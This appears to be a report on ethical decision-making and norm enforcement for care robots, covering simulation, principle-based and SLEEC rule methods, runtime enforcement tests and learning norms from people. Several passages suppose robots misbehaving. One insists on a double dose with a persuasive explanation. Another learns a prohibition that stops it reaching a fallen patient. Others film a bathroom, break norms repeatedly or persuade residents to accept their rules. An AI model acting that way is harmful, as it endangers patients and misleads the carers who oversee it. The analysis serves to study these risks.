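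All these trials were very simple. Overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions, and the designers gave the Nao a very crude model of a person, in which she walks straight towards the place she is facing, stops when the robot is within half a metre, and likes it to obey. Vanderelst and Winfield say a good enough model of people may be the hardest part to build. They think the model only has to be as complex as the robot's job requires, and cite RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is while it lifts her. This also supports task-specific competence, because a lifting robot needs a model of bodies and discomfort but not of grief.

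The method also covers only one part of morality, the consequences of actions. A robot that rated only Mr Smith's future health, for example, would readily lie to him. A philosopher quoted by Winfield in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* grants that the robot can attend to consequences, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that it is much harder to imagine building a robot that follows duties or virtues.

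Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, warn that whatever lets a robot predict and prevent harm to people can equally be used to exploit or hurt them. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield explained his serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In 2025 he wrote that no ethical robots existed outside research and that none seemed likely for some years. By March 2026 he was developing standards for ethics and transparency in robotics, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

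### How the methods compare with written rules

The table compares the three methods with written rules such as SLEEC rules.

| Method | What people specify in advance | How the robot can explain a choice | What happens in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Triggers, responses and exceptions | By citing the rule and exception that applied | The robot follows its default, or no rule applies |
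| The Andersons' principles | Duties, a way to score actions, and judged cases | By citing part of the principle and the cases behind it | The robot applies the principle to new scores |
| HERA | A model of each situation, with causes, intentions and values | By naming the theory and the condition the action breaks | The robot has no verdict until someone supplies a model |
| Simulation | A simulator, the possible actions, and a way to rate outcomes | By reporting what it predicted for each action | The robot simulates the new situation, well or badly |

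The Andersons' method and simulation have an advantage over written rules when familiar features appear in new combinations. If the doctor prescribes a different drug, the reminder robot needs only a few new numbers, whereas a team using written rules might have to revise several time limits and exceptions. Winfield's robot needs no new rule if the person approaches the hole from another side. In Elektor's *Ethical robots and robot ethics*, Winfield said that his team programs how a robot chooses among its options, not the thousands of situations it might meet.

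But the team still decides what those options are. The robot in the 2014 experiments could move to various points around the hole but couldn't shout "Stop!", which most people would try first.

None of the methods handles a relevant fact well if nobody included it. One example is the woman who refuses her evening tablet because she has already taken one from the drawer. A robot that follows written rules treats her refusal like any other if no rule mentions the drawer. The Andersons' robot does worse at first. The doctor's figures assume that she has missed a dose, so the predicted harm grows by the hour and the robot becomes more insistent. Its email to the doctor may save her, because he can phone and ask. HERA would need a model that includes the earlier tablet. If it used a model of ordinary refusals, it would wrongly predict that persuading her to take the tablet makes her healthier.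 A simulator that doesn't represent overdoses would predict that a second tablet is harmless.

The explanations would also sound convincing. The Andersons' robot could urge her to take the second tablet and cite the duty to prevent harm, along with the ethicists' correctly judged cases behind it. The doctor would learn more from a list of the facts the robot had used, since he might notice that it had never checked how many tablets were left.

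## Running and revising norms on a working robot

A robot has to apply its norms to facts that keep changing, such as how many tablets are left in a packet. The norms can change too, for example when a patient's daughter moves in and takes charge of the medicines. A change in the facts, if the robot detects it, is much easier to handle than a change in the norms.

### How SLEEC@run.time works

Runtime enforcement deals with changing facts. De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcement system, SLEEC@run.time, for their rehabilitation robot. It has three main parts:

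1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions, such as "the patient did fewer repetitions than expected".
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs a formal model of the rules, which works out what the robot now has to do.
3. An executor translates this obligation into tasks, and the robot's own software carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

When no rule applies, the robot continues its task. Because the enforcement system is separate from the software that plans the robot's work, engineers can add it to many kinds of robot, including ones that learn.

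One rule covers a patient who stops exercising during a training session. Let *s* mean that she has stopped, *f* that she did fewer repetitions than expected, *e* that the robot has already encouraged her, and *p* that the exercises have caused her physical problems. The rule and its three "unless" clauses then work like this:

- s ∧ ¬f → show the next exercise after one minute
- s ∧ f ∧ ¬e → encourage her
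- s ∧ f ∧ e ∧ ¬p → ask her on the screen how she wants to go on
- s ∧ f ∧ e ∧ p → suspend the session and alert a nurse

Suppose a woman is meant to raise her leg ten times and stops after six. The robot encourages her to do the other four. If she still doesn't continue, it asks whether she would like, say, a longer rest or some water. If the exercises have hurt her, it tells her that it is suspending the session and alerts a nurse, who checks whether she can go on.

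Each clause applies only if all the earlier ones are true, so the robot responds strangely to pain at other moments. If her knee starts to hurt at the sixth raise, the robot first encourages her to keep going. If the pain starts at the tenth, she has done everything expected of her, so *f* is false and the robot shows her the next exercise a minute later.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot can tell a patient who has lost motivation from one who has a physical problem, without interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They say the robot's main program should handle severe problems, outside the SLEEC rules. That program can use a smartwatch that tracks the patient's heart rate and glucose, but the watch won't detect a sore knee. It seems safer to put the clause about pain in a separate rule that applies whenever the patient is hurt.

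The enforcer also does nothing about events the rules don't mention, such as a patient who starts crying. De Sanctis and colleagues count the robot's state as ethically respectful when no rule applies, but only on the assumption that the rules are complete.

### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcement system on 750 cases, each with random values for the conditions in the nine rules. The system produced the obligation they expected in every case.

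A test program sent the monitor conditions, such as the patient stopping early or the room being too warm, and also stood in for the robot's actuators. The researchers ran the tests on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, partly so that a care robot's own perception couldn't affect the results. So the tests show that the system carries out its rules correctly, but not that a robot can count leg raises or recognise pain.

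They also don't show that the rules are good. The researchers worked out the expected obligations from the rules themselves. If a test case had a patient who finished her exercises in pain, the robot would have passed by showing her the next one. (Four experts had reviewed the rules separately.)

The delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds on average, and passing messages and other processing took the rest. This delay hardly matters when the robot is talking to a patient, but it doesn't include the time a real robot would need to interpret its camera images, which could be much longer. The enforcement software also ran on a separate computer that the robot reached over WiFi, so a hospital would have to decide what the robot should do if the connection failed,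 as Rob's did.

De Sanctis and colleagues then tested how the delay grows with the number of rules. They generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadruples it. A set about the size of one written for a self-driving car, with 39 rules, took about 15 milliseconds.

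This growth in running time is no problem for a robot with one job, but it would be a problem for a robot with rules for every part of life. Sets of around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds. If the same trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, 3,000 clauses would take about 35 seconds. Engineers could avoid this delay by loading only the rules for the current setting, if the robot can recognise which setting it is in.

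The researchers also made a separate proof of concept with ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. Using the rule about stopping, ARI displayed an exercise and, in another situation, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This shows that the system can control a real care robot. But the prototype used only one of the nine rules and didn't implement time limits, so it left out the one-minute rest.

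### Changing the rules during operation

Some changes don't require a new rule. When a patient complains of being tired, the same robot encourages her unless she has said that she prefers to exercise in silence. She can change this preference every day. The people who wrote the rule have approved both responses, and a check of the rule covers both, so all the earlier guarantees still hold whichever she chooses.

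De Sanctis and colleagues designed SLEEC@run.time so that people could add or revise rules later. It keeps the model of the rules on a server, and someone can upload a new version while the robot is running, without altering the rest of the system. In their tests, though, they uploaded each rule set before the run began, so they did not test what happens if the rules change while the robot is following one.

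Changing a robot's rules while it is working could easily cause trouble. One robot, for example, has five minutes at mealtimes to wake a sleeping patient and must alert a nurse if it fails. If someone uploads a new rule set after three minutes, the robot could finish the task under the old rule, restart the five minutes, or abandon the task. The researchers note that a robot must be in a stable state before its behaviour can safely change, but someone also has to decide which unfinished duties carry over.

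In this design, experts in SLEEC rules revise the rules, while an administrator configures the system and inspects its logs. Patients and nurses who want a new rule would presumably have to persuade the experts. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a later version could let the user negotiate with the robot over what it must do. That would be appropriate when a patient wants a longer rest, but not when a patient wants to stop the robot from alerting a nurse.

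A new rule can conflict with an old one or prevent the robot from doing something useful, but it can't allow behaviour that the old rules prevented. Removing a rule may allow something that people wanted to prevent, though it can't create a conflict. Editing an "unless" clause can both create conflicts and allow unwanted behaviour. The team therefore has to recheck the whole set of rules after most changes, although earlier tests of the enforcement software remain valid.

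The team also has to check the robot's design again. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for verifying a model of the software's design against a particular set of requirements. If the set changes, the old proof doesn't show that the robot can meet the new requirements in time. Some robots may be unable to meet them at all, since *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015) shows that not every agent can fully comply with every set of norms.

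Calinescu and colleagues point out that, because guardrails are separate from the robot's core software, a team can update them when a consent or emergency procedure changes, without fully retraining the robot. But in their process the old rules also shaped the training data, so after an update the trained part of the robot may keep selecting actions the old rule required, and the guardrail will have to block them each time. A guardrail that blocks actions also can't supply a response the robot never learned.

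In another approach, developers write a separate version of a task for each "unless" clause. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) have the robot switch between these versions as conditions change. For the curtain rule, one version opens the curtains, another refuses and explains why, and a third warns the user and then opens them. Experts write the rules, so adding a clause with a new response requires them to approve it and developers to program it.

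Casadei and colleagues describe the design but report no test results. They also mix the two readings of "unless". In their prose, the last true exception takes precedence, but their formula also requires all the earlier exceptions to be true. The choice of reading can determine whether anyone alerts a nurse, as the example of the woman with the sore knee shows.

### Adapting to each user

Some norms depend on users the designers have never met. One patient may want the robot to explain everything it does, while another finds this patronising. Calinescu and colleagues call for robots that can detect such differences and update their behaviour in response, as human carers do. They cite recent work on "norm-aware workflow adaptation", by a team that includes two of them, as exploring how to do this. A workflow is the sequence of tasks a robot carries out, and adapting it might mean serving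 lunch later to a patient who prays at noon.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, Olson and Salas-Damian (2025) let changing norms guide the robot's planning, which gives what they call "adaptive guard rails". This is better than making a plan and then blocking parts of it. But the guard rails protect people only as well as the current norms do, so it matters a great deal who can change those norms.

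A patient should be able to authorise norms about her own lunch, but not about her neighbour's privacy. It is less clear whether she should be able to tell the robot to stop recording how much she eats, because the data is her own but her doctor may use it to set her insulin dose.

Calinescu and colleagues consider making robots this adaptable, while keeping the formal guarantees established during development, an open problem. Until someone solves it, those guarantees may no longer hold once a robot changes its own workflow for a patient.

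### Learning norms from people

A robot could also learn norms by watching or asking people. Sarathy (2019) argues in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* that hard-coding norms is not enough, because norms can change as members join and leave a society.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, developed a method for this in 2017. Each norm has a lower and an upper limit, as in the earlier library examples, and the learner updates both after each observation:

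- new limit = *p*₁ × old limit + *p*₂ × evidence, where *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1

In the simplest case, the evidence is 1 if someone treats the action as permitted and 0 if they treat it as not permitted. Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1. A learner that knows nothing starts with the limits 0 and 1. If the first piece of evidence is 1, the limits become 0.1 and 1. If the next is 0, they then become 0.09 and 0.9.

The choice of *p*₂ determines how quickly the robot adapts. Suppose the robot is almost certain that a patient should have her evening dose, and her daughter then skips the dose every night. If each night counts as evidence against the norm, the upper limit falls below 0.5 after a week when *p*₂ is 0.1, and after 69 nights when *p*₂ is 0.01. Neither value works in every case. If the daughter is neglectful, a robot using 0.1 would soon learn to accept the missed doses. If the doctor has stopped the drug,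 a robot using 0.01 would keep pestering the family for two months.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated learners that moved from a library into a boardroom, using evidence from the experiment with photographs of everyday scenes. The location was always certain for one learner but uncertain for the other near the doorway. The table shows some of the resulting limits.

| Action | People who said it was permitted | Learner that knew where it was | Learner unsure at the doorway |
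|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Drinking in the library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

The learner that was uncertain at the doorway counted observations made near there as evidence about both rooms. It ended up with narrower limits than the other learner, but in the first three rows those limits exclude the true figure. It also produced an estimate for drinking in the library, although it had received no evidence about that. A narrow range therefore shows that the robot has a lot of evidence, but not that the evidence is about the right place. A robot that is supposed to ask for help when it is uncertain may not ask if it has confused two settings.

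With this method, everyone the robot observes contributes to a new norm, and nobody in particular authorises it. The designers can give some people's evidence more weight, for example by trusting nurses more than visitors, but someone who reliably knows the norms doesn't necessarily have the authority to change them. A visitor may know that the ward allows no phone calls after nine, but she can't change the rule.

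Checks made before deployment don't cover norms that the robot learns later. Because Sarathy and colleagues' method represents each norm explicitly, a team could in principle turn the learned norms into rules and check them before the robot acts on them. This would be much harder with a neural network whose behaviour had changed without any explicit norms.

Ayub and Wagner (*What am I allowed to do here?*, 2020) ran a version of this method on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, including bathrooms, kitchens and a library. At each one, Pepper filmed its surroundings and either named the kind of place or reported that the kind was new. It was right about four of the five places of a new kind and four of the five of a familiar kind. The experimenter then gave it the correct answer, so its mistakes didn't affect which norms it attached to which place.

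Pepper next asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were permitted there, and the experimenter typed the answers. It learned, for instance, that it could talk loudly in the kitchen but not in the library. It also learned that it wasn't permitted to use its camera in a bathroom, but by then it had already filmed the bathroom to identify the room. A designer could avoid this by having the robot ask before it enters an unfamiliar room.

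Asking people about norms makes it clear who authorised each one, which is an advantage over learning by watching. But Pepper treated the first answer about a norm as certain, so one person answering as a joke could teach it that shouting in the library is acceptable. It also chose its questions at random and never asked about six of the thirty combinations of place and action. Ayub and Wagner left for future work the step of having the robot act on what it had learned.

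Language models learn norms quickly from interaction, but incompletely. In *NormGym* (2026), the stronger models' beliefs about the norms improved rapidly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were fully correct. The models kept breaking norms after that, so they had plenty of chances to learn more. They also learned mainly from their own violations, although a competent learner should be able to learn from seeing others break a norm and face the consequences. If a care robot learned this way, its patients would bear the effects of its mistakes while it learned.

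### Adapting and staying verified

A team can avoid some of the trade-off between adapting a robot and keeping it verified by deciding beforehand what may change. For example, it could let each patient choose how long the robot waits before repeating a reminder, from ten minutes to an hour, and check the rules for the whole range, so that the guarantees hold whatever the patient chooses. Thirty yes-or-no preferences allow more than a billion combinations, but a solver doesn't have to check them one by one if the preferences appear in the rules as conditions.

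The disadvantage is that the robot can adapt only in ways the team has thought of. It can handle the daughter taking charge of the medicines if someone included that option. If no one did, the robot could propose a new rule, ask the person with the authority to approve it, and keep to the old rule until the software has checked the new one. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) recommends something similar, based on how people seem to manage. Agents would follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and create new norms by agreement when this is feasible and worth the effort. Its simulated agents only learned and followed existing norms.

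Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a doctor stops a drug on Friday and nobody can check the new rule until Monday, the robot will keep urging the patient to take it all weekend. Nurses should therefore be able to suspend a behaviour immediately, even if adding one takes longer.

Letting the robot learn new prohibitions without approval can be dangerous, even though a robot that does less seems safer. Suppose it learns never to enter a woman's bedroom when the door is shut. If she falls behind the door, the prohibition stops the robot from reaching her, although the team had proved that it would respond to falls. The team needs a short list of duties that neither learning nor suspending a rule can override, such as getting help for someone who doesn't respond. Each duty on the list makes the robot more predictable, but it also prevents changes that a patient might reasonably want.

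Somebody also has to keep revising the robot's norms after it is sold. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that norms never permanently fit the values of the people who live under them, because people come and go and their values change. They propose refining the norms systematically and also influencing people's values. The second proposal is worrying in a care home, where a robot could end up persuading residents to accept its rules. If the manufacturer has to recheck the rules after every change, it has a financial reason to discourage changes. A care home should therefore find out before buying a robot how long a revision takes and who pays for it.
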